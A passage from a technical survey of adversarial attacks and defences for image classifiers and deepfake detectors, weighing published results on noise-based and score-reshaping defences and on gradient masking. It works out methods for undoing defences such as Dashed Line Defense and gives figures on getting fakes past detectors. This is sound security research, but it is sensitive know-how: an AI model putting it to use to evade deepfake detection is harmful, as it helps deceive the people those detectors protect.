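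Input noise can change the label of an ordinary image. At a noise level of 0.02, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. When Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of repeats for each attack, the protection varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the noise raised the failure rate from 3% to 48% for Bandits, which estimates slopes, but only from 2% to 12% for Square Attack and from 1% to 5% for NES. On ImageNet, Bandits failed on 54% of images and Square Attack on 10%.

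Against Square Attack, noise was more useful when combined with adversarial training, which let the defender raise the noise level to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone stopped the attack on 50% of images, and the combination stopped it on 73%. On ImageNet, the figures were 16% and 39%.

A related method adds noise to the values inside the network. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method improves resistance to both score-based and label-only attacks, with little effect on accuracy.

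### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, propose a form of randomness that never changes the label. For each query, the defence draws a positive number $m$ from a uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$, and multiplies every logit by it. The ratio between any two class probabilities becomes

$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{m}.$$

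If class $i$ was ahead of class $j$, their ratio stays above 1 for any positive $m$. The classes therefore keep their order, and the model's accuracy doesn't change. The confidence can still vary widely. A detector that gives a fake image a logit of 1 would normally report 73% confidence, but if $m$ ranges from 0.5 to 10, it may report anything from 62% to more than 99.99%.

The defence doesn't change any image's label, so every adversarial example for the undefended model also fools the defended one. PGD on the logits also works as before, because multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change the sign of the gradient.

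Dashtbani and colleagues compared the defence with the other kinds of noise on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The perturbation budget was 0.05, and attackers could make 10,000 queries per image. Without a defence, Square Attack succeeded on every image.

| Defence | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Square Attack success, single queries | Highest success with 5 to 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise of 0.02 | 3.4 | 79% | 95% |
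| Noise inside the network | 0.6 | 71% | 87% |
| Output noise | 0.4 | 66% | 89% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 60% | 74% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 43% | 76% |

Random Logit Scaling did best in both columns. The wider range helped considerably against single queries, but averaging removed that advantage. The figures with repeats may be too low, because an attacker who repeats every query 100 times has only 100 rounds in a budget of 10,000 queries.

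The paper argues that the defence provides "genuine robustness" and does not just delay the attack, because success rates rose by only about two points when the budget grew from 5,000 to 10,000 queries. The results with averaging contradict this, since an attacker who used the same budget differently succeeded far more often.

The defence also makes the confidence scores less reliable. Dashtbani and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and 4.5% with the wider one, while it was 2.6% with output noise. They say the defence suits applications where the top label matters most, and that applications that rely on accurate confidence scores may need additional calibration.

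Averaging is the only adaptive attack they tried against Random Logit Scaling, and a more direct one seems possible. Their threat model lets the attacker see the scaled logits. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three highest logits in order, then

$$\frac{m z_1 - m z_2}{m z_1 - m z_3} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}.$$

The random factor cancels in the ratio, which reaches zero when the two leading classes tie, so an attacker could use it to track progress without repeating any query. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio avoids saturation because a common scale factor cancels in the same way. If the service returns probabilities, their logarithms give the same ratio unless the probabilities are rounded to 0 or 1, which would often happen with $m$ in the hundreds.

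This method needs at least three classes, so it would not work on a detector with a single logit. Averaging repeated queries would work if the service returned the scaled logit. If $m$ ranged from 0.5 to 10, an attacker would need about 134 repeats per image to distinguish, with 95% certainty, between two logits that differ by 10%. Raising the upper limit to 1,000 would increase this only to about 163, because the average of $m$ grows almost as fast as its spread. The attacker could also ignore the scores and use a label-only or transfer attack, which the scaling does not affect.

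## Reshaping the scores to mislead the search

An attacker can average away random noise by repeating a query, but a defence that alters scores by a fixed rule returns the same scores for the same image every time. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence of this kind, known as AAA, which alters the model's finished logits so that progress towards a wrong label looks like failure to the attacker.

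### Reversing the trend inside each interval

Attacks such as Square Attack keep a change to the image only if it lowers the margin. AAA divides all possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reflects each margin about the middle of its interval. If $m$ is the true margin, the service shows

$$m' = c - (m - c), \qquad c = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{m}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau,$$

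where $c$ is the midpoint and the half brackets mean rounding down.

Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 6. A true margin of 5 lies between 0 and 6, so the service reflects it about the midpoint, 3, and shows 1. If the attacker finds a change that lowers the true margin to 4, the service shows 2. The margin appears to have risen, so the attacker discards a useful change. The attacker also accepts changes that raise the true margin, which then drifts towards 6. From there, the attack would succeed only if a single step took the true margin below zero. The shown margin stays positive as long as the true one does, so the defence doesn't change the label.

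This linear version jumps at the edge of each interval. The service shows a true margin just above 6 as almost 12, and one just below 6 as almost 0. Because an attacker might notice the jumps and guess the rule, Chen and colleagues also designed a smooth version, AAA-sine:

$$m' = m - \alpha\tau \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi(m-c)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.7.$$

With $\tau = 6$, this formula lowers the shown margin from 6 to 0.2 as the true margin falls from 6 to about 4.3. The shown margin then rises to 5.8 as the true margin falls to about 1.7, after which both fall to zero. An attack that accepts only steps that lower the shown margin gets stuck near a true margin of 4.3. It would have to jump to a true margin below about 0.04 to lower the shown margin further.

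AAA also tries to make the model's confidence more accurate. It searches for a set of logits that minimises

$$|\text{margin} - m'| + \beta\,|\text{confidence} - p^*|,$$

where $p^*$ is the confidence after dividing the original logits by a temperature, which the developer tunes on separate images, and $\beta$ sets the balance. Both aims are compatible when there are many classes, because different sets of logits can have the same margin but different top probabilities. (With two classes, the margin alone determines the confidence.) On CIFAR-10, AAA-linear reduced the expected calibration error from 3.5% to 2.5%. The search added about 14% to the processing time per image.

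### A higher score than adversarial training

Chen and colleagues ran Square Attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

| Defence | No attack | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 39.38% | 0.09% |
| Random noise on the image | 91.05% | 60.83% | 49.15% |
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 78.30% | 67.44% |
| AAA-linear | 94.84% | 81.36% | 80.59% |

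AAA is not more robust than adversarial training, despite its higher score (80.59% against 67.44%). Square Attack found adversarial examples for practically every image the undefended network classified correctly. AAA does not change the predicted labels, so those examples would fool the defended network too. Its robust accuracy is therefore close to zero against an attacker who finds them some other way, whereas adversarial training removes some adversarial examples altogether.

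Chen and colleagues accept that AAA does not protect against white-box, transfer or label-only attacks, but consider the last two impractical or inefficient. Their evidence on label-only attacks depends on how much the attacker may change the image. They gave one such attack 2,500 queries against the undefended network and measured the length of each change (the square root of the sum of squares). The network kept 94% accuracy when changes were limited to a length of 1.5, but only 10% when the limit was 2.5.

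An attack that trains substitute models on the returned scores also did much better than Square Attack, reducing AAA-linear's accuracy to 49.63%. A developer can combine AAA with adversarial training. This combination had 80.13% accuracy under Square Attack and should keep whatever protection the training gives against other attacks.

### Switching direction when the search stalls

The obvious way to attack AAA-linear is to accept changes that raise the displayed margin. Chen and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy after 100 queries from 81% to 57%. The same attack lowered AAA-sine's accuracy only from 78% to 76%, and they concluded that the sine version also misleads adaptive attackers. They added that real attackers would not know which defence they faced and would need extra queries to find out.

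One hundred queries is very few. An attacker who always prefers rising margins also gets stuck on the sine curve, at the points where the shown margin peaks. But each stretch of the curve blocks only one of the two preferences, so an attacker can get past it by switching between rising and falling margins.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended networks classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. Their attack starts as ordinary Square Attack. After 23 failures in a row, it begins to accept only changes that raise the margin, and it switches back the next time it stalls. On a WideResNet, accuracy with AAA-linear fell from 73.4% under the ordinary attack to 22.2%, and accuracy with AAA-sine fell from 52.4% to 36.8%. Both versions also lost accuracy on the other two networks, a RegNet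 and the vision transformer MaxViT.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested the same idea on AAA-sine with CIFAR-10 images and up to 10,000 queries. Switching after ten failures raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%, but the average successful attack needed 2,946 queries instead of 115. One likely reason is that the margin rises in both directions from the bottom of a dip, so an attack there may go back the way it came. AAA-sine therefore slows the attack, and a strict query limit would preserve some of its benefit.

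### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues concluded that any smooth curve is vulnerable to switching, because an attacker can follow each rising or falling stretch. Their own rule, Dashed Line Defense, breaks the curve into many short pieces. It also divides the margin into intervals of length $\tau$. If $b$ is the lower end of the interval and $r = m - b$ is the distance above it, the service shows one of two values:

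$$\text{upper branch: } b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r, \qquad \text{lower branch: } b + h\tau - h\,r.$$

The branch parameter $h$, between 0 and 1, sets the height at which the branches meet. Fu and colleagues used $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$. They divided each interval into 50 strips, which alternate between the upper and lower branch.

As the true margin falls, the shown margin falls on the upper branch and rises on the lower branch. An attack that accepts only changes that lower the shown margin will eventually accept an image on the lower branch. It then stalls, because every smaller true margin in that interval has a higher shown margin. An attack that accepts only changes that raise the shown margin stalls on the upper branch, where smaller true margins have lower shown margins.

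The theorem in support of the defence concerns a randomised version, which picks the upper branch with probability $p$ at each query. It has three assumptions:

- The original image has a true margin of at least $\tau$.
- The attack never changes the image by more than a fixed distance in one step.
- No change of that size moves any class score by $s/2$ or more, so the margin moves by less than $s$.

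Under these assumptions, an attack that accepts only falling margins succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - s)/s \rfloor},$$

even with unlimited queries. To cross the last interval, the attack has to accept at least $\lfloor (\tau-s)/s \rfloor$ images, and all of them must fall on the upper branch.

The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on $s$. With $\tau = 6$ and $p = 0.5$, the limit is about 0.05% if $s$ is 0.5, but 25% if $s$ is 2. If $s$ is above 3, the limit is 100%, so there is no guarantee. Square Attack makes large changes, and in the experiments its ordinary version succeeded on about 30% of images against the randomised defence on the WideResNet.

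A second theorem sets a lower bound on the average number of times a switching attack must change direction, $2\lfloor(\tau-2s)/s\rfloor\,p(1-p)$. With $s = 0.5$, the bound is five. At 23 failures per switch, five switches use about 115 of the 2,500 queries, so the theorem alone does not rule out a successful attack.

### An attack that hardly uses the scores

The table shows the WideResNet's remaining accuracy under four versions of Square Attack. The last column is for the fixed version of Dashed Line Defense, which Fu and colleagues recommend.

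| Changes the attack accepts | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that lower the shown margin | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| The same, plus half of the others | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Switching direction after 23 failures | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

The last row is good evidence that the switching attack, which badly damages AAA, does little against Dashed Line Defense. Fu and colleagues also present the defence's lowest result, 60.9%, as its worst-case performance. That result came from a simulated-annealing attack that left even the undefended network at 58.1%, so it is weak evidence of how well the defence works.

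Simulated annealing accepts a change that worsens the shown margin, raising it by $\Delta$, with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts at 25 and falls by 0.3% at each step. At first, the attack accepts a change that raises the margin by 1 about 96% of the time. The temperature takes around 1,070 steps to fall to 1, and the attack still accepts such a change 37% of the time at that point. The attack therefore searches almost at random for much of its budget.

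An attack that relies so little on the scores will produce similar results whether or not a defence has altered them. In another test, which limited the length of the whole change, simulated annealing left MaxViT with 81.6% accuracy without a defence and 81.5% with Dashed Line Defense. None of the four attacks used the two-branch rule's formula.

### Recovering the true margin

Fu and colleagues argue that the rule creates ambiguity because an attacker can't determine which branch an image is on. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, checks this claim with their published formulas.

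Within each interval, the upper branch covers shown margins from $b + h\tau$ up to $b + \tau$, and the lower branch covers those from $b + h\tau$ down to $b$. The branches meet only at $b + h\tau$, where both correspond to the same true margin, $b$. Fu and colleagues themselves list this separation among the rule's properties. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can therefore identify the branch from the shown margin $m'$. With $b = \tau\lfloor m'/\tau \rfloor$ and $u = m' - b$, the true margin is

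$$m = \begin{cases} b + \dfrac{u - h\tau}{1-h} & \text{if } u \ge h\tau,\\[2ex] b + \dfrac{h\tau - u}{h} & \text{if } u < h\tau. \end{cases}$$

With the published settings, $h\tau$ is 1.8. The table works through four examples.

| True margin | Branch | Shown margin | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Upper | 8.5 | 6 + (2.5 − 1.8)/0.7 = 7 |
| 5 | Lower | 0.3 | (1.8 − 0.3)/0.3 = 5 |
| 4.9 | Upper | 5.23 | (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9 |
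| 4 | Lower | 0.6 | (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4 |

The margins shown to the attacker look chaotic, but each corresponds to a single true margin, so the attacker can recover the true margins without making extra queries or knowing how the strips alternate. With the recovered margins, ordinary Square Attack would make the same choices as on the undefended network, where it reduced accuracy to 1.6%. Fu and colleagues did not test this attack.

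If the service returns probabilities instead of logits, the shown margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the top two. Rounding would make the recovery less exact, since an error on the lower branch grows by a factor of $1/h$, or about 3.3. It could also put a margin at the edge of an interval into the wrong interval.

Fu and colleagues rejected the randomised version for practical use because of a different attack. An attacker can repeat a query until two different values appear, then keep the larger one, which always falls when the true margin falls. Fu and colleagues calculate that this takes five queries on average when $p = 0.5$, but the correct average is three. This attack works without knowing $\tau$ or $h$, while an attacker who knows them needs only one query against either version.

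AAA-linear is just as easy to undo, because reflecting a margin twice gives back the original. If the service shows a margin of 5 as 1, the same formula turns 1 back into 5. In practice, the recovered margin is approximate because AAA also adjusts for confidence. AAA-sine hides more, since with $\tau = 6$ a shown margin of 3 could mean a true margin of about 0.6, 3 or 5.4. The attacker would need other information to choose between them.

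### How much depends on secrecy

A rule that maps each true margin to a different shown margin loses no information. It protects the model only while the attacker doesn't know the rule or its parameters. The values of $\tau$ and $h$ are easy to replace, but an attacker may work them out by querying the system, so they may not qualify as the small secret that Kerckhoffs's principle allows.

The same two numbers determine the answer to every query, so an attacker can test guesses about them. If a series of images changes gradually, the true margin should too. Using a correct guess to undo the distortion would turn the jumpy displayed margins into a fairly smooth sequence, while most wrong guesses would leave jumps. Nobody has reported how many queries this would take. Fu and colleagues have published their code and settings, so an operator who kept the defaults would be using two publicly known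 numbers.

A defender can hide more by reporting the same margin for several different true margins, as AAA-sine does, but then ordinary users can't recover the true confidence either. Dashed Line Defense can move the margin by up to $\tau$ but lacks this protection, because the original margin is still recoverable.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposes a rule that an attacker can't undo with two numbers, because it depends on the model's own gradient at each image. Let $f$ be the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, and $\tilde f$ the same gap in the probabilities that the service returns. Gradient Confusion Defense looks for returned probabilities $\tilde p$ that solve

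$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \langle \nabla_x f, \nabla_x \tilde f \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde p - p\|_1 \le 0.5,$$

and keeps the top class the same. The constraint limits the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities. If the inner product is negative, an attacker who follows the returned scores downhill moves uphill on the true ones.

The defence can't solve this problem exactly, because the slope of the returned scores depends on the solution. Instead, it assumes that the returned logits change with the image in nearly the same way as the true logits, because their values are close. This argument is weak, since two functions can have similar values but very different slopes, and the defence is itself an attempt to create such a pair.

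The paper's measurements suggest that the returned scores turn the attacker's search off course without reversing it. For ten ImageNet images, the angles between the true and returned gradients ranged from about 25° to 84°, with many near 50°. For ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed between 25° and 28° during a Square Attack. At any angle below 90°, a small enough step down the returned gradient still lowers the true gap.

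For very small random steps, the chance that the returned scores give the wrong sign is the angle divided by 180°. This is about 15% at 27° and 28% at 50°, so most comparisons would still be right. Square Attack takes much larger steps, which may explain why the defence works better in the experiments than expected from these angles.

The theorem about slope-estimating attacks is also weak support. It gives an upper limit on the size of the true gradient during the attack. A negative inner product is supposed to raise this limit, but the measured angles imply a positive one. Even a higher limit would not prove that the attack takes longer, a problem shared by Qin and colleagues' analysis of input noise. The theorem also assumes that the service sometimes returns the true scores, and its limit involves dividing by the probability of this. The actual defence never returns them on purpose, so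 the limit would require dividing by zero.

In the experiments, attackers had 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05. Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, 43.4% with AAA-sine and 30.7% with Gradient Confusion Defense. The defences ranked differently on an ImageNet vision transformer, where the paper also tested two adaptive attacks.

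| Attack on the vision transformer | Success against AAA-sine | Success against Gradient Confusion Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 26.7% | 33.8% |
| Square Attack, averaging ten repeats | 21.9% | 24.0% |
| Square Attack, switching direction after ten failures | 40.5% | 30.1% |

The defence's worst result is the plain attack's success rate of 33.8%, since an attacker can always use the plain attack. The paper gives the worst case as 30.1%, which is the higher of the two adaptive results. The 33.8% rate is still lower than AAA-sine's worst result of 40.5%, and slightly lower than the 36.2% for Random Logit Scaling under averaging.

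Neither adaptive attack targets the way Gradient Confusion Defense works. Averaging repeated queries is pointless against a fixed rule, since nine of every ten return an answer the attacker already has. Switching direction exploits the regular rises and falls of AAA. A more relevant test would give the attacker a substitute model, whose gradients might help predict how the defence distorts the scores.

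Some of the protection may come from changing the scores more than AAA does. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the total change in the probabilities averaged 0.58, compared with 0.28 for AAA, and reached 1.25 for one picture. The average is above the stated limit of 0.5, possibly because the defence rescales the probabilities and corrects the top class after applying the limit. The paper reports that the defence adds about 15% to the processing time, which is surprisingly little for a method that needs gradients at every query.

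## How deepfake detectors fail, and where their gradients are masked

Undefended deepfake detectors can be much easier to fool than ordinary image classifiers. In 2020, Carlini and Farid looked for the smallest changes that would make CNNSpot, Wang and colleagues' detector, accept fakes as real. They measured the length of each change with pixel values from 0 to 1. With the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, changes of length 0.02 got half the fakes past the detector, and changes of length 0.1 got 99.9% past. An object classifier with the same architecture needed changes more than 16 times as long before its performance fell to chance. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, a change of length 0.02 alters each pixel value by about 1/76 of a brightness level.

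Their other attacks on CNNSpot made changes large enough to survive saving in an ordinary image file.

| Access | What the attacker changed | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Each pixel value, by at most 1/255 | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| White-box | A patch covering 1% of the image, identical on every fake | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| White-box | One input to the image generator, identical for every fake | 0.99 | 0.17 |
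| Transfer | Each pixel value, by at most 1/255 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

For the transfer attack, Carlini and Farid trained their own smaller detector on images from ProGAN, the generator whose images CNNSpot was also trained on. This substitute was fairly poor, with an AUROC of 0.85, but the image changes calculated on it still reduced CNNSpot's AUROC to 0.22. That is far below chance, so the operator could not fix the detector by lowering its threshold.

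Carlini and Farid suspected that CNNSpot had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression, because the average change needed to fool it had a regular pattern that lined up with the 8-by-8 pixel blocks that JPEG divides an image into. They did not confirm this explanation.

Later tests found similar weaknesses in other detectors. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for AI-image detectors, ran white-box PGD on seven detectors with budgets that included 16/255 and 32/255, and found that they generally lacked robustness. Attacks computed on one detector transferred mainly to detectors with related architectures.

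### Detectors that measure reconstruction error

Detectors without a trained classifier are also vulnerable. AEROBLADE measures the perceptual difference between an image and its reconstruction by a generator's autoencoder. The autoencoder rebuilds its own generator's images well, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. HFI subtracts the error for a blurred copy, which reduces the influence of plain backgrounds. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy.

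In August 2026, *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* tested all three on 100 real photographs and 300 fakes from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The attack used a public autoencoder's gradient to make the fakes harder to rebuild. It did not use the detectors, so all three were tested on the same altered images. Their AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. Attacks calculated on one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another.

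The sample was small, and the main tests used only part of RDD. Full RDD also checks how well the diffusion model itself can reconstruct the image. On 100 Midjourney images, this check considerably weakened one version of the attack but helped much less against the stronger one.

One attack on HFI stalled in a way that resembles gradient masking, but the cause was that its objective did not match what the detector measures. The attack tried to shift the autoencoder's internal representation of the image, and it stopped improving beyond a budget of 4/255. With one autoencoder, the AUROC settled at about 0.4 and then rose slightly, although a larger budget should never help the defender. When the attack targeted the reconstruction error directly, the AUROC kept falling.

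Attacks on ordinary classifiers can transfer to these detectors too. In *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024) used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to attack CNNSpot, then tested the resulting images on AEROBLADE and on DIRE, which trains a classifier on reconstruction differences. Average precision, which is about 50% for a random ranking of equal numbers of fake and real images, fell from 80% to 47% for AEROBLADE and from 100% to 43% for DIRE.

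### The ImageCLEF competition

The 2026 deepfake task at ImageCLEF, an evaluation campaign for image analysis, tested fakes against detectors, some of which the fakes' makers had not seen. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) report that one team submitted 1,002 generated faces with changes of at most 2/255. The faces evaded the organisers' detectors 90% of the time and the participants' detectors 57.6% of the time.

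The team had calculated its changes on 12 detectors whose weights it had. Kim and colleagues suggest that the organisers' detectors probably had architectures similar to these, while the participants' were less familiar. Their explanation would fit the transfer results in *RAID*, but they do not identify the detectors.

These rates don't isolate the effect of the changes, because Kim and colleagues report no official score for the unchanged faces, some of which might have evaded detection anyway. The rates also leave out false positives, which matter because a detector that labels most pictures fake is hard to evade but of little use. The team's own detector caught 88% of the participants' fakes, but it correctly labelled only 57% of one set of real photographs and 43% of another.

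### When momentum makes no difference

All these attacks found adversarial examples, but some standard attacks on undefended detectors fail surprisingly often. Diao and colleagues compared three that differ only slightly. I-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign step, starting from the original image. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so it follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one. PGD, as they ran it, was I-FGSM with a random starting point within the perturbation budget.

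Each attack took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The test used both real and fake images, but only those the detector had labelled correctly, and an attack succeeded if it changed the label in either direction. The table gives white-box success rates for CNNSpot and for a detector based on MobileNet, a small network. The last column is for Diao and colleagues' own attack, which combines gradients from randomly altered copies of the image and several variants of the detector.

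| Detector | Source of the fakes | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | PGD | Their own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | ProGAN | 52.1% | 52.1% | 78.3% | 98.9% |
| MobileNet | ProGAN | 75.4% | 75.4% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| CNNSpot | Stable Diffusion | 78.3% | 78.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| MobileNet | Stable Diffusion | 58.9% | 59.0% | 97.1% | 100% |
| CNNSpot | StyleGAN2 (faces) | 67.5% | 67.5% | 100% | 100% |
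| MobileNet | StyleGAN2 (faces) | 60.4% | 60.4% | 100% | 100% |

Adding momentum barely raised the attack's success rate, even though the plain attack had failed on 22% to 48% of images and so left room for improvement. A random start raised it by 21 to 40 percentage points.

To find out why, Diao and colleagues took 500 images produced by each attack on CNNSpot, calculated the gradient of the loss at each image and plotted its components. (They report 75,000 components, but 500 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 75 million, so they either plotted a sample or miscounted.) After I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, most components were close to zero. When they gave MI-FGSM a random start, the components grew larger, and the average rate at which its images fooled other detectors rose from 40.4% to 58.6%. They concluded that detectors of AI-generated images mask their gradients.

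### Saturation, noise and other explanations

Robustness cannot explain these failures, because the better attacks found adversarial examples for almost every image within the same budget. Carlini and Farid had also defeated CNNSpot with changes an eighth as large, by lowering its raw score directly instead of raising the loss.

The plot of gradient components is weaker evidence than the success rates. The gradient of the loss shrinks as a detector becomes more confident, so if an attack fails and the detector remains confident, the gradient at the final image will be small whatever caused the failure. A small gradient would not have stopped these attacks, because I-FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, and the momentum method adds up rescaled gradients. A gradient of exactly zero would have stopped them, but the plot does not distinguish exact zeros from very small numbers.

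The success rates suggest that many gradients were exactly zero at the start. I-FGSM can't change an image whose gradient is zero, and momentum doesn't help because the running total of gradients is also zero. An unchanged image can't fool another detector either. On the StyleGAN2 faces, the images that I-FGSM computed on CNNSpot fooled CNNSpot, DenseNet and MobileNet at the same rate, 67.5%. This is what would happen if about a third of the images never changed and the rest fooled all three detectors. Diao and colleagues did not report how many images stayed unchanged, so this is an inference.

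Saturated logits could produce such zeros. If software calculates the probability before the loss, as in the invented linear detector from earlier sections, the gradient for a fake is exactly zero once its logit $z$ exceeds about 17. For a real image, the gradient is proportional to the probability of "fake", which is close to zero. Because 32-bit numbers can represent values down to about $10^{-38}$, this gradient stays nonzero until $z$ falls to about −87. With such software, saturation would stop attacks on fakes at much less extreme logits than attacks on real images.

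In every row of the table, I-FGSM failed on fewer than half of the images. If half of the images were fakes, this is consistent with a fault that affects only fakes, but it doesn't prove one. Separate success rates for fake and real images would help to show whether there is such a fault. Running I-FGSM on the logit without a random start would be a more direct test. If saturation caused the failures, this attack should succeed on nearly every image. Diao and colleagues report neither result for I-FGSM.

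A random start could also help because it adds noise of up to 8/255. A detector that relies on faint traces of the generator may mislabel the noisy image before PGD takes its first gradient step. Measuring the success rate of the noise alone would show how much of PGD's advantage comes from the noise.

Saturation and sensitivity to noise may both have contributed. In the invented linear detector, a random start typically moved the logit by only 0.07, too little to bring many images out of saturation. If random starts did bring most of the saturated images here out of saturation, these detectors must respond to noise much more strongly than the linear one does.

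Diao and colleagues recommend randomised attacks as the remedy. But Mahmood and colleagues, who found zero gradients in undefended ballot classifiers, warn that the gradient can return to zero after the first step, so a random start does not reliably work. If saturation is the cause, attacking the logit removes it.

The evidence is also too limited to support the conclusion that many detectors rely on gradient masking to hinder transfer attacks. The gradient plots cover only CNNSpot, and the white-box comparisons cover two architectures. Masking made CNNSpot a poor substitute model for transfer attacks, but we can't tell from this whether the target detectors mask their own gradients.

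### Very confident outputs

The clearest measurements of unintended masking come from the ballot classifiers. Athalye and colleagues had listed numerical instability as an accidental cause of shattered gradients, and Mahmood and colleagues traced it through the last layer of a ResNet-20. For one image, with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, the probability of the wrong class was too small for the software to represent, so the gradient was exactly zero. A similar-looking image, with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, kept a nonzero gradient. A network with two logits can therefore reach much higher confidence than the single-logit detector above before it loses its gradient.

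The effect on measured robustness depended on the training data. For a ResNet-20 trained on both ambiguous and clear marks, an attack using the ordinary loss left 65% accuracy at a budget of 16/255, while the same attack on the logits left 0%. For a version trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, both attacks left 100% accuracy at 8/255. With no limit on the size of the changes, the ordinary loss still left 100%, while the logit loss left 0%. The second network's gradients were masked at 8/255, but the logit attack found no adversarial examples at that budget either.

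Deepfake detectors could easily become this confident, because many of them almost perfectly separate real images from fakes made by a generator they were trained on. CNNSpot reached 99.6% accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images after training on images from that generator. However, neither Diao and colleagues nor Carlini and Farid report how often a deepfake detector's gradient is exactly zero.

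### Filters, transforms, compression and cropping

Some detectors begin with a fixed filter that removes most of the picture and keeps its fine noise. Kim and colleagues report that an early version of their attack got a gradient of zero through such a detector and evaded it 0% of the time. That version smoothed its changes, and the filter removes smooth variation, so together they cancelled the signal. A revised attack evaded the same detector on 83.4% of images. On its own, a plain filter has a usable derivative because it only adds and subtracts weighted pixel values. A detector that also rounds or clips the filtered values could mask gradients by itself, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

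Frequency transforms should not mask gradients either. The usual ones express an image as a sum of wave patterns and lose no information, so backpropagation can run through them. Carlini and Farid attacked a detector by Frank and colleagues, which Diao and colleagues classify as frequency-based. The detector caught 99% of ProGAN fakes before the attack and none after the attack changed half of the pixels by the smallest possible step. Diao and colleagues found that frequency-based detectors respond to relatively few frequencies. This may make attacks harder to transfer to them, but an attacker with the detector's weights can still find those frequencies.

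Preparing an image for the network with ordinary image software can interrupt the gradient calculation. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020), a study of the video detectors XceptionNet and MesoNet, avoided this by including resizing and brightness scaling in backpropagation. JPEG compression would also interrupt the calculation, but only if the detector compresses each incoming image. CNNSpot's designers compressed images only during training, which does not affect the gradient later.

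Cropping to the face causes a different problem. Kim and colleagues found that their changes became less effective when a detector cropped the image first, though the loss varied widely between detectors. They could not fool both versions of the detectors within 2/255. Cropping a fixed area has a correct gradient, which is zero for the discarded pixels, but the attack had been calculated for the whole image rather than the crop the detector received. Masking could still occur in the step that finds the face, because the software typically rounds the crop's position to whole pixels. None of these studies measured that effect.

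### What a single attack can hide

These results show that high accuracy under one gradient attack can overstate a detector's robustness. Among the ProGAN images that CNNSpot originally labelled correctly, its accuracy is 48% under MI-FGSM, 22% under PGD and 1% under Diao and colleagues' own attack, all with the same budget. A paper that used only MI-FGSM could accurately call the 48% a white-box result, but that figure reflects the choice of attack more than the detector. The paper could also check for all five warning signs and still miss this gap, because none of them compares an attack with and without a random start.

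Resistance to a single transfer attack can be just as misleading, because the more effective attack can differ between detectors. When Diao and colleagues used CNNSpot as the substitute model, MI-FGSM fooled GramNet on 9.7% of images, while PGD fooled it on 67.7%. For FreqNet, the rates were 10.5% and 48.9%. However, MI-FGSM fooled UnivFD, which uses features from the general-purpose vision model CLIP, more often than PGD did (24.2% versus 11.5%).

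A combined success rate for real and fake images can understate the most important risk, that a fake will pass as real. In one transfer test against LGrad, Diao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 50.2% of images overall, but on 85.8% of fakes and only 14.6% of real images.

Low attack success can also mean that the detector was already missing the fakes. A version of CNNSpot trained on Stable Diffusion detected only 1.2% of images from ADM, another generator. A transfer attack succeeded on only 5% of the images in the ADM test set that this detector had labelled correctly, but nearly all of those images were real. The attack succeeded on all of the few fakes among them.

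## Defences tested on deepfake detectors

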